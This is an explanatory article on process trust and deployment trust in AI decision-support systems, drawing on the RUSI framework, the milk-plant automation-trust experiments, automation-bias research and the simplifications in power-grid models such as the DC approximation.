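# Process trust and deployment trust in AI decision-support systems

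## What do process trust and deployment trust mean?

An AI decision-support system is software that predicts, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. The operator is the person who acts on the output, such as a clinician, weather forecaster, grid dispatcher or military staff officer. Process trust is the operator's trust that the way a model turns inputs into outputs is sound enough for the decision. Deployment trust is the operator's trust that a particular model is the right one to rely on in a given situation and over a given period. Neither term has a settled definition, and the 2022 defence paper that uses both mostly gives them wider meanings than these.

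In an invented example, a dispatcher in an electricity control room has a transmission line close to its limit on a hot afternoon and two models to consult. The fast model recommends opening a switch now. It lumps thousands of households into a single load figure, which is an abstraction: it leaves out or groups details of the world so that the model can handle them. It also replaces the full power-flow equations with straight-line versions that are close to them under normal conditions, which is an approximation. The slow model solves the full equations, but engineers built it to plan a day ahead, and the plan it produced this morning shows no overload.

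The dispatcher has to ask whether the lumping and the straight-line equations are good enough for a decision about this one line, which is a matter of process trust. She also has to ask which model to use for the next ten minutes, which is a matter of deployment trust. She can have one kind of trust in a model without the other. She may find nothing wrong with the planning model's equations but still not use it, because it works from this morning's load. Or she may doubt the straight-line equations but use the fast model anyway, because nothing better will produce an answer in time. Dispatchers may also not trust such tools at all. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) treats lack of trust as a current barrier to putting learning agents into control rooms.

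The soundness of an AI system's process matters even when only a person has the authority to act. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that the label "decision support" creates a "reassuring illusion". By the time the person decides, algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted the data, and may have dropped information the person never sees. For example, a dispatcher may approve the switching after software has chosen which lines to show her in red.

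### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on organisational, sociological and psychological work, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation. Research on people and automation often starts from this definition. The dispatcher would hardly need to trust the system if they could check every output by hand in a second, or if a wrong switch did no harm.

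Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Other definitions they collect treat it as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the state of being exposed to someone else's conduct. To distinguish these, they use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, and reliance, which means acting on the system's output, is a behaviour.

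Operators do not always rely on a tool they trust. They may have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Conversely, a dispatcher may rely on advice she distrusts because procedure requires it. A log of how often operators accepted a recommendation is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust the model.

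Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is how well the system actually does what people trust it to do, regardless of what anyone believes about it. A model from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), separates the machine's cues, such as error rates or highlighted inputs, from the user's perceptions, the attitudes that follow from them, and the resulting behaviour. This distinction matters because cues can mislead. The paper cites a study in which novices trusted an algorithm's output simply because it was a number.

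Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty automated navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers that could have helped them.

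Two other notions from Lee and See are less well known but more directly relevant to the dispatcher. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a model catches 95 in 100 overloads on ordinary days and 60 in 100 during storms, but the dispatcher trusts it almost equally in both. Her trust may be about right on average over a year but badly wrong on the days that matter. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of a system instead of to the whole. Deployment trust in the operator's sense requires very specific trust, in a particular model, in a particular situation, for a particular length of time. An operator who only "trusts the AI" in general has no basis for choosing between two models.

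Lee and See say such trust should rest on three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* briefly describes performance as what the system is doing, process as how it does it, and purpose as whether people are using it as its designers meant. For the fast model on the dispatcher's screen, these would be its record on past overloads, its straight-line equations, and its intended use in switching decisions.

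Process trust and deployment trust do not correspond neatly to process and purpose, two of Lee and See's three bases of trust. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes Lee and See's "process" as the system's fit to the situation and to the operator's goals, a counterpart of integrity in a person. On that reading, process includes fit to the situation, which is the core of deployment trust as defined here. A track record, which counts as performance, the third basis, is surely relevant to both kinds of trust if it is broken down by situation. It seems better to treat all three bases as evidence an operator can use for either kind of trust.

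### The five trust points of the RUSI paper

In a June 2022 paper on military command, Balis and O'Neill propose a framework based on existing literature and interviews with people in defence, universities and industry, but not on experiments. It has five "trust points" at which they think an appropriate level of trust is crucial: deployment trust (the purpose for which people use AI), data trust (the inputs), process trust (how the data is handled), output trust (what the AI generates) and organisational system trust (the whole environment in which people use it).

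Deployment trust here means trust in the decision to use AI in specific circumstances. Society has to be willing to allow the use, the organisation has to sanction it, and individuals have to be willing to work with AI in that role. Consent at one of these levels does not guarantee consent at the others. In 2018, for example, employees at Google, the supplier, forced the company out of a military contract. In military coalitions, allies may also disagree about which uses are acceptable. Deployment trust concerns whether AI should be doing a job at all, which people can decide without comparing models.

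Process trust covers how a system aggregates, analyses and interprets data, but Balis and O'Neill insist that it must also extend to the human processes that feed the technology, work alongside it and receive its outputs, including how an organisation trains its people and puts its teams together. They report that confidence in British defence's decision-support systems was high at the time, partly because the algorithms were simple and predictable and the few users had helped to develop them or knew those who had. They call this second source of confidence transitive trust, meaning that trust in a person passes to the thing the person made.

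Balis and O'Neill's best illustration comes from the French Army and doesn't involve AI. When the army brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. To restore it, the army made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. This showed the paratroopers that the person who knew the machine best would stake his life on a random sample of its output. The jump was quite good evidence of the machine's results and the supervisor's sincerity, but it didn't show how the machine worked. Balis and O'Neill expect this sort of trust to weaken as AI systems spread to users who have never met a developer.

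Data trust is hard in war because an adversary may inject false data or swamp a headquarters with irrelevant material. Output trust is easier for things that someone can check, such as the position of one's own forces, than for an enemy's intentions. Organisational system trust concerns whether headquarters, the commander's role and the distribution of authority are fit for using AI. The authors consider it arguably the most critical of the five points.

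### The narrower sense

A later chapter of the same paper, on command, uses both terms with a different emphasis. Balis and O'Neill observe that a brigade headquarters neither needs nor could cope with detailed information about individual soldiers. They say AI will likewise have to simplify to avoid overwhelming a headquarters with data, and that this requires "'process trust' in the use of those abstractions and approximations". They also expect headquarters to need several AI systems, each better or worse suited to different scenarios and time horizons (how far ahead a prediction or decision reaches), and say that making decisions may come to include "determining which AI model to trust (deployment and process trust) in specific situations".

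That is almost the operator-level sense, except that the words in brackets tie the choice of model to both kinds of trust, whereas the definition here assigns it to deployment trust alone. The bracketed wording is reasonable, since it is hard to choose between two models without some idea of what each leaves out. Still, having separate terms helps distinguish separate mistakes. A dispatcher who uses the day-ahead planning model for a ten-minute decision has chosen the wrong kind of model. A dispatcher who picks the right kind but fails to notice that its shortcut breaks down in extreme heat has made a different mistake, and would have needed different evidence to avoid it.

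The passage is only a few sentences long and doesn't redefine either term. Other defence writers don't seem to have adopted the narrower usage. Neither term appears in two 2024 papers on AI for wargames by Scotty Black and Christian Darken of the US Naval Postgraduate School, although the papers cover both subjects. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* describes coarse abstractions of a game board and software that switches between models. Its companion paper, *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, warns that abstractions inherently discard information. The defence company QinetiQ repeats both terms in the broad five-point sense, but it is not an independent source, because the RUSI paper builds on an earlier QinetiQ report.

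Outside defence, "process trust" can mean something else entirely. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) it covers work that goes round in cycles of generating, testing and revising code, where trust depends on the agent's reliability across repeated steps. A reader who comes across either phrase should therefore check which of these is meant:

| Usage | Process trust | Deployment trust |
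|---|---|---|
| Five trust points of Balis and O'Neill | Trust in the handling of data and in the human processes around the machine | Trust in the decision to use AI in given circumstances, at the level of society, organisation and individual |
| Operator-level sense, used from here on | An operator's trust that a model's workings, including its simplifications, are sound enough for the decision | An operator's trust that this model is the right one for this situation and time horizon |
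| *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* | Trust in reliability across repeated steps of software work | No counterpart under this name |

### Do the trust points multiply?

Balis and O'Neill claim that their trust points are "multiplicative", so if trust in any one of them is zero, overall trust is zero. Taken as arithmetic, with each point scored from 0 to 1, this means that five scores of 0.9 give an overall score of only about 0.59 (0.9⁵). An organisation that wanted an overall score of 0.9 would need about 0.98 at every point.

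The claim about zero is plausible in many cases. A commander who is certain that the enemy has corrupted the data will not act on the output, however good the algorithm. Multiplying the five values gives zero when any of them is zero, but so does taking the lowest value or the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product). When no value is zero, the results of the three rules differ widely. With five values of 0.9, the product is 0.59, while both alternatives give 0.9. If process trust falls to 0.3 and the rest stay at 0.9, the product is about 0.20, the lowest value is 0.30 and the geometric mean is about 0.72. The paper's reasoning gives no grounds for preferring the product to the other two.

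The product also depends on how many points one lists. Splitting data trust into trust in the training data and trust in the live data, each scored at 0.9, lowers the product from 0.59 to 0.53, although nobody has become less trusting.

It is also unclear what a trust value of 0.9 would measure. Scores on a 1-to-7 questionnaire have no true zero, so multiplying them is not meaningful. Probability is the most promising candidate, and one of the definitions that Lee and See collect connects trust with the subjective probability of future events. On that reading, 0.9 is the operator's probability that a given point will hold up, and the product is the probability that all five will.

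But the simple product rule holds only for independent events. If five things each have a 0.9 chance of holding up, the chance that all five hold up can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.5 if no two failures ever coincide, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up to 50%. It is 0.9 if all five always hold up or fail together. The figure of 0.59 is correct if the five are independent.

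The assumption is probably false. Balis and O'Neill themselves note that predictability, which they discuss under output trust, also affects deployment trust and process trust. They add that most people don't know how a mobile phone works and trust it because it has served them well. Similarly, a dispatcher who has watched a model give a hundred correct warnings will probably think better of its equations, even if she has never seen them. Her trust in the outputs has then raised her trust in the process, so the two numbers can't be adjusted independently.

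Multiplying the trust levels also fits poorly with the paper's own advice. Balis and O'Neill recommend strengthening the other trust points so that users don't have to rely too heavily on process trust as AI grows harder to understand. But a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them, so if process trust is 0.3, overall trust is at most 0.3, even with perfect trust at every other point. They also say that the separate levels may vary as long as overall trust is positive, but five levels of 0.1 meet that condition with an overall trust of 0.00001.

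The product of these elements also doesn't measure whether the trust is deserved. If a model is bad, low trust in it is correct, and a higher product would be worse. The multiplication claim is best read as a warning that one missing element can cancel out the rest. There are exceptions, since an officer who thinks her headquarters' structure is hopeless may still act on a good weather forecast.

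### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some people hold that the word "trust" does not apply to AI systems. Balis and O'Neill describe a classical view in which trusting someone means believing in both their competence and their goodwill, and trust exists only where betrayal is possible. Present AI systems have no intentions and so cannot have goodwill, which means an operator can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* partly agrees, stating that benevolence arguably requires intention and that purely technological systems have none.

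The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes the objection further. According to Balis and O'Neill, she argues in her 2018 essay "No One Should Trust AI" that we do not need to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and we can hold people to account when it fails.

Balis and O'Neill reply by adapting the concept. Trust in their sense involves expectations about the AI's performance and assumes no motive on its part. They hold that positive expectations of its behaviour may be sufficient for trust, whatever the intention, and they point out that computer scientists, governments and ordinary users already talk this way. This is a weak answer to the philosophical objection. Anyone who thinks that trust requires the possibility of betrayal will say that Balis and O'Neill have described confidence in a device and called it trust. They more or less admit this when they say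 that they have "slightly" adapted the term.

It is less clear that this matters much for an operator. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability but does not mention betrayal, and the dispatcher is vulnerable to a wrong recommendation whether or not the system can betray her. The proposed substitute, "reliance", already refers to behaviour in this field, so another word would be needed to describe the attitude of a dispatcher who thinks highly of the fast model but has no time to open it. "Confidence" might work, although some writers reserve it for a judgement about a single event.

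Definitions of trust can borrow too much from human relationships. *Learning to run a power network with trust* adopts Charles Green's "trust equation", in which trust requires credibility, reliability and intimacy. Credibility and reliability apply easily to software, but it is hard to say what intimacy between a dispatcher and a switching algorithm would be or why it would be desirable.

But Bryson's emphasis on people remains relevant whichever terms are used. A machine-learning paper that shares its main title with the RUSI one, *Trust in AI* (2022), distinguishes trust in an AI from trust in whoever deploys it. According to the paper, the AI is best understood as a tool whose behaviour a tester can probe by running it repeatedly on identical input, which is impossible with a human. The person or company behind the tool may have values and incentives that conflict with the user's, so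 it is reasonable to ask about their goodwill. Balis and O'Neill likewise expect that in mature applications the trustee will usually include both the system and its provider.

The dispatcher can confirm by testing that the fast model gives the same answer to the same input, but she can't learn from these tests whether the vendor chose flattering test cases for its accuracy figures. Her results also apply only to the version she tested. When the vendor updates the model, she needs new evidence of how it behaves and some reason to believe what the vendor says about the change.

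## How do operators come to rely on a machine's advice?

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated milk plant, where operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. Researchers introduced faults into the equipment, asked operators how much they trusted it, and recorded how long they left the controller in charge. The controller acted on its own, whereas a decision-support system only advises. But like the plant operators, a dispatcher deciding whether to accept a recommendation compares what the machine can do with what she could do without it.

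### The milk plant

The best-known of these studies is Muir and Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation* (1996). Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk ran from a vat through a pump and a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised, while cooler milk went round again and hotter milk went to waste. Six male engineering students tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They could set the pump's rate themselves or switch the pump to automatic.

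The pump's response to a setting could be exact, wrong by a constant amount or erratic. The display of its rate could vary in the same three ways, which gave nine versions of the plant. In the rebuilt simulation, a constant error meant the pump ran 10% faster than the operator had asked.

Muir and Moray found that the students' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. This seems fairly sensible, because a harmless fault in a pump may be a warning of a harmful one but is little evidence about a different machine.

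The students left the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time. Their average score was 97.3%, so perhaps they didn't much need automatic control.

### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator's choice depends on her confidence in her own skill as well as her trust in the machine. John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments on a similar plant with three automatic controllers. Lee's two well-known papers with Moray, from 1992 and 1994, belong to the same line of work, and he later wrote the review with See.

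In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 paper, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. Operators may have learned to work around it.

In the second experiment, operators rated their self-confidence in running each part of the plant by hand, as well as their trust in its controller. A time-series model based on these ratings and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A third experiment, with different faults, gave a similar result and linked the biases to operators' general attitudes towards automation. The percentages include the biases, so they don't show how much trust and self-confidence would explain alone.

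The usual summary of this work is that the difference between operators' trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task themselves predicts whether they use the automation. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) cites the 1994 paper for the claim that people often do without automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

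A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an operator's use of automatic control, as a percentage of the time, follows this rule:

use now = 0.6 × use last time + 0.5 × (trust − self-confidence) + 14

The first term represents habit, and the 14 represents the operator's bias in favour of automation. Ana has a trust of 70 and a self-confidence of 50, on scales from 0 to 100. Her use stays at 60%, because 36 + 10 + 14 = 60. A fault then cuts her trust to 40. Her use falls to 45% on the next trial (36 − 5 + 14) and to 36% on the one after, and eventually settles at 22.5%.

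Ben has the same trust and bias as Ana throughout, but his self-confidence is only 30. His use of the automation starts at 85% and settles at 47.5% after the fault. Both now rate their trust at 40, yet Ben uses the automation more than twice as much as Ana. Anyone who inferred trust from use alone would conclude that Ben trusts the machine more than Ana does.

The difference between operators' trust in a machine and their confidence in themselves predicts whether they will rely on it, but not whether they should. That depends on how accurate the machine and the operator actually are, and operators can misjudge either. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites work by Chong and colleagues in which people blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes and went on relying on it. The model above would predict this if an error lowers self-confidence as much as it lowers trust,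 because the difference between them, and therefore the reliance, would stay the same.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments?

Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's study in Japan with twelve male students, and then again with twelve engineering students, half of them women. Lee excluded those whose simulated plants crashed, which left nine people in one study and ten in the other. The first group left the pump on automatic for about 64% of the time and the second for about 27%, compared with 12% in the original study.

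These figures differ greatly, though the tasks were nearly the same. Lee suggests several reasons, including the spread of everyday automation since the 1980s, differences between Canada and Japan, and a task so hard at first that it undermined people's self-confidence. The settings may also have differed, because the original paper omits some of the plant's default values. Whatever the reason, the typical level of reliance in any of these experiments can't be assumed to hold in a control room.

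The result that failed to replicate concerns how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that faith, the expectation that the machine will cope with future situations, was at first the best predictor of overall trust. Dependability, meaning whether one can count on the machine to do its job, came next, and the predictability of its behaviour came last. In Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout, and in the second, at every point but one. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an atlas of replications, records the published version of the first replication as a failure. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) called for more replications. Samples of six, nine or ten people are probably too small to settle the order of three closely related ratings.

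The link between trust and use matters more for decision support, and the replications provide mixed evidence for it. In the first, trust and use of automatic control had a correlation of 0.31. But that figure pools 324 ratings from nine people, of whom three ran the pump only by hand and three only on automatic, so it may largely reflect differences between people who never switched modes. In the second, the correlation was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero.

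Lee's second replication also compared trust with self-confidence in 90 cases, one for each person in each version of the plant:

| | Cases | Time on automatic | Manual adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust above self-confidence | 33 | 31% | 19 |
| Self-confidence above trust | 49 | 25% | 45 |
| Equal | 8 | 18% | 22 |

People who trusted themselves more than the pump adjusted it by hand far more often, as the theory predicts. But the difference in time on automatic was small, and when the two ratings were equal, that time was the lowest, though it should have fallen in the middle. *The dynamics of trust*, another pair of simulated process-control experiments, found that trust was related to how people allocated tasks to automation, and that this relation was weaker when the partner was human. On balance, the difference between trust and self-confidence is a good first guess about why someone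 uses a machine, though the later evidence for it is thinner than its reputation suggests.

### Misuse, disuse and where trust comes from

Lee and See take two terms for bad reliance from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation where they should not. Disuse occurs when people reject automation that could have helped them. In Lee and See's example of trust leading to misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash.

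Using the day-ahead planning model for a ten-minute decision is misuse even if the model has no faults, because its builders assumed a different use. If a dispatcher ignores the fast model on an ordinary day, when it would have caught an overload she missed, that is disuse. Neither term depends on how one case turns out, so someone who follows a bad model and gets lucky has still misused it.

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of studies from 2002 to 2013 offers an account of where the underlying trust comes from. As Jieun Lee describes it, they divide trust into three layers:

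- Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as workload and perceived risk, and on the person's own state, such as mood and self-confidence.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Some of it exists before first use, for example from a brand's reputation, and the rest develops as the person watches the system perform.

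For an operator choosing a model, learned trust is the most useful of these because it can reflect what a particular model has done. Situational trust differs from deployment trust, which should change with features of the situation that affect the model's performance. A tired dispatcher may trust a model more at 3 a.m. because she doubts her own judgement, although the model is no better then than at noon.

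### Judging a system by its cues

Learned trust can also be wrong, because operators rarely observe trustworthiness directly. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) propose a Trustworthiness Assessment Model of how people judge it. The model separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness and connects the two through cues. It builds on psychological research into how people judge each other's characters. For example, someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the person is an extravert.

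In the model, the accuracy of a judgement depends on four conditions. Suppose that the fast model's record on past overloads is the best evidence of how well it will do today:

1. The cue must be relevant. The record of past overloads qualifies, but a polished map does not.
2. The cue must be available. The record is no help if the vendor keeps it in a file that dispatchers can't open.
3. The operator must detect it, which she may fail to do if it sits in a corner of a crowded screen.
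4. The operator must use it properly. If the record covers only mild summers, she should give it less weight during a heatwave.

A failure at any of these steps can give an operator a mistaken view of the model. So improving a system won't necessarily make operators trust it more, and they can come to trust a bad system because of attractive but irrelevant cues.

Schlicker and colleagues also describe how judgements pass between people. A certification body assesses a system and issues a label, a manager sees the label and approves the system, and the dispatcher sees that the manager approved it. Each assessment becomes a cue for the next person. Three endorsements may then look like three pieces of evidence when they all rest on a single test. This is a longer chain of the transitive trust that Balis and O'Neill describe.

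Schlicker and colleagues present a theory but do not test it. The theory is still more useful in practice than a general appeal for calibrated trust, because it helps identify why trust is miscalibrated. For example, if dispatchers overrate a model because nobody shows them its record in storms, training them to be more sceptical is the wrong remedy.

### What do people do after seeing an error?

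A machine's errors are very noticeable, and people may give them too much weight. In psychology, algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of human judgement despite evidence that people should rely on the algorithm. Schlicker and colleagues cite the standard reference, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, for the finding that people seem to underestimate a system's trustworthiness after seeing it fail. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* describes a related idea, all-or-none thinking, which is the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error.

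Giving up on a machine after one error is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a dispatcher is right 70% of the time on her own, and a new model is either good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). She doesn't know which, so she gives each an even chance. She then expects the model to be right 75% of the time, which makes it worth following. But its first recommendation turns out to be wrong. A poor model makes four times as many errors as a good one, so the chance that she has a good one drops from 50% to 20%. She now expects the model to be right only 66% of the time, so she would do better deciding alone.

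But if the model had given nine correct recommendations before the error, the chance that it was good would still be about 91%, and its expected accuracy about 87%, so abandoning it would be a mistake. The example assumes all errors are alike. If the wrong recommendation came during a storm, the dispatcher might sensibly stop using the model in storms and keep it for calm days.

Other evidence shows people relying on a system for too long after it errs. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six empirical studies. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants said they trusted the AI less afterwards, but their reliance fell less than their trust ratings did, and they continued to over-rely on it.

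These findings may not conflict. People can lose a lot of trust in a machine and still follow its advice because they doubt themselves even more, or because checking takes effort. Six studies are too few to show which reaction is more common, let alone to support a claim that people in general defer to algorithms or avoid them.

### Automation bias in national security

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether the reaction depends on how much people know about AI. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario with the help of a human or an AI decision aid. Horowitz and Kahn use "automation bias" to mean any reliance on AI beyond what its reliability justifies, a broader definition than following advice against other available evidence.

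Horowitz and Kahn expected the relationship between experience of AI and reliance on it to be a curve, and it was. People with the least experience were slightly more likely to be averse to AI. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject become overconfident. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the aid was described as highly competent also had effects.

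The sample is far larger than those of the milk-plant studies, and most of the national samples represent the adult population (those from China and Russia represent only urban adults). But respondents already differed in their knowledge of AI before the survey, and those who knew more may also have differed in other ways that could help produce the curve.

The respondents were also not military operators. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this doesn't matter much, since fairly junior personnel would do such a task and there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. That is debatable, because a trained operator, unlike a survey respondent, has practised with a particular system, knows some of its faults and answers to a superior. A survey of individuals also can't reproduce the pressure of organisational habits, which feature in Horowitz and Kahn's own example of what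 can go wrong. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and established practice had favoured the automated settings.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. In the milk-plant replications, people marked a 100-millimetre line to show, for example, how far they trusted the pump. Separate questions covered the pump's control, its display and its ability to cope with future states. Such questions are easy to ask and can distinguish aspects of trust, but the answers may not match what people do. In Lee's first replication, average trust fell from about 83 to 75 when the display became erratic, while average use of automatic control stayed between 60% and 68% in all nine versions of the plant.

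Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a similar result from 1994. Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, which brought their confidence closer to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Researchers therefore need to measure behaviour separately from confidence, but they often don't. Of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed, only two offer evidence on how behaviour changed, and none formally tested whether reliance followed the system's performance.

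The simplest behavioural measure is how often the operator agrees with the system, and it can be badly misleading. Take ten invented cases in which software recommends either opening a switch or waiting. One of the two is right each time, and the software is right in eight cases and wrong in two. Three dispatchers handle the same ten cases:

| | Dana | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
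| Accepted its correct advice | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Rejected its wrong advice | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Decided correctly | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Dana always agrees with the software, so she adds nothing to the eight it would have scored without her. Emil and Farah have the same agreement rate, but Emil rejects the software's two errors, while Farah accepts both and rejects good advice. Counting correct acceptances and correct rejections separately reveals this difference and shows what help each person needs. Dana needs to learn to spot errors, and Farah needs to learn both to spot errors and when to accept advice.

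Even these counts leave out what the dispatchers would have decided alone. If Emil would have been right in nine cases without advice, the software has not helped him. To find out, a researcher has to record Emil's decision before and after he sees the recommendation. The fair test of the combination is whether it does better than both the person and the software alone.

Correct rejection is also hard to measure when a system makes few errors. Emil's perfect score is based on two cases, and someone tossing a coin would reject both errors a quarter of the time. If the software were right 98% of the time, a researcher would need about a hundred recommendations to see two errors. Planting wrong advice is quicker, but operators who see many errors in a test may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

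### Which kind of trust did the experiments test?

Most of these experiments reveal little about process trust. Jieun Lee's second replication comes closest, because Lee asked participants about their understanding of the pump and the heater. After their first run with the automatic controller, seven of eleven participants said that a high score mattered most to their trust in the pump, and the other four said that understanding the mechanism did. So most of this small group judged the machine by its results. Process trust in a model requires asking whether its inner workings leave out something important, and nobody asked that about the simulated pump.

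More of the evidence bears on deployment trust, though indirectly. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one component did not spread to an independent one, which suggests that people can keep their trust specific to one machine. They also asked about people's faith that the pump would cope with other states in future, which is close to asking whether one should rely on it in a new situation. Mehrotra and colleagues report a 2008 experiment with a combat identification aid, in which people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. An operator choosing a model needs to know, among other things, how reliable it is under given conditions.

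The nine-country survey and the work on algorithm aversion mostly concern trust in general, or the choice between a machine and human judgement. In the milk plant, too, operators chose between the automatic pump and manual control. A direct test of deployment trust would give people two models, each better under different conditions, and record whether they switched to the right one when conditions changed.

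## What does an AI leave out or simplify when it models a situation?

Every model simplifies, so an operator can't require completeness for process trust. She needs to know which details a model leaves out or alters, and whether those simplifications could change her decision. Some arise during an AI system's training, and others come from older engineering methods that the system builds on.

### Seven kinds of simplification

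| Simplification | Example in a control room | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted variables | The model tracks power flows but not voltages | A voltage falling to an unsafe level |
| Grouping of units or places | One load figure for a whole district | An overloaded cable within the district |
| Coarse time steps | One value every five minutes | A peak that lasts one minute |
| Linearised relations | A straight line in place of a curve | An error that grows with load |
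| Surrogate model | A fast learned model that imitates a slow simulation | Large errors in cases unlike its training examples |
| Learned internal features | A neural network's own summary of the grid | Anything the summary ignores |
| Proxy objective | Fewest overloaded lines, in place of a secure grid | How badly the remaining lines are overloaded |

When a model groups items and keeps only their total, it loses how that total is distributed among them. Suppose two cables, each able to carry 6 megawatts (MW), supply a district that uses 10 MW. A model that has only the total can't distinguish a harmless split of 5 and 5 MW from a split of 8 and 2 MW, which overloads one cable.

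Coarse time steps have a similar effect. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe control rooms that use forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours. If each step were an average, a line at 110% of its limit for one minute and 91% for the other four would appear to be at a safe 95%. They also point out that current tools solve for one snapshot at a time, so operators have to work out the later consequences themselves. Some power stations take hours to start, so the best action for 3 p.m. may be impossible unless someone began it at noon.

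Learned features are harder to examine because nobody chose them. An engineer who groups households can record that choice, but a neural network forms its own internal summary of its inputs during training, and no list of its assumptions exists. Marot and colleagues compare such networks to fast human intuition, which works on a learned representation of reality, so a machine and an operator may interpret the same situation differently. For example, if readings from two substations always rose and fell together in the training data, a network might learn to treat the substations as one. The dispatcher would have no reason to suspect this until the readings diverged.

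A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what people want. A model that represents the grid perfectly can still give bad advice if it optimizes the wrong target.

### The DC approximation

The "DC" approximation is a standard shortcut for calculating how much power each line in a grid carries. Despite its name, it applies to alternating-current grids. The voltage at each end of a line rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, and the two ends are slightly out of step. Engineers express this gap as an angle, d. If the line has no resistance, and so loses no energy, the flow is:

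flow = (V1 × V2 / x) × sin(d)

Here V1 and V2 are the voltages at the two ends, as fractions of their normal value, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current apart from resistance. The DC approximation sets both voltages to 1. It also replaces sin(d) with d itself, measured in radians, because the two are nearly equal for small angles:

flow ≈ d / x

The equations for a whole grid then become linear, and a computer can solve them very quickly. The table compares the two formulas for the same line, with x set to 1:

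| Both voltages | Angle difference | Sine formula | DC formula | DC figure too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10° | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.5% |
| 1.00 | 30° | 0.500 | 0.524 | 4.7% |
| 0.97 | 10° | 0.163 | 0.175 | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 10° | 0.141 | 0.175 | 24% |
| 0.90 | 30° | 0.405 | 0.524 | 29% |

Low voltages cause much larger errors here than wide angles do, but voltages of 0.9 are unusual. According to *Power Flows with Flat Voltage Profiles* (2022), controls on transmission networks keep voltages within a few percent of normal, and assuming equal voltages is easier to justify than ignoring resistance. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) states that angle differences usually stay below 30 degrees.

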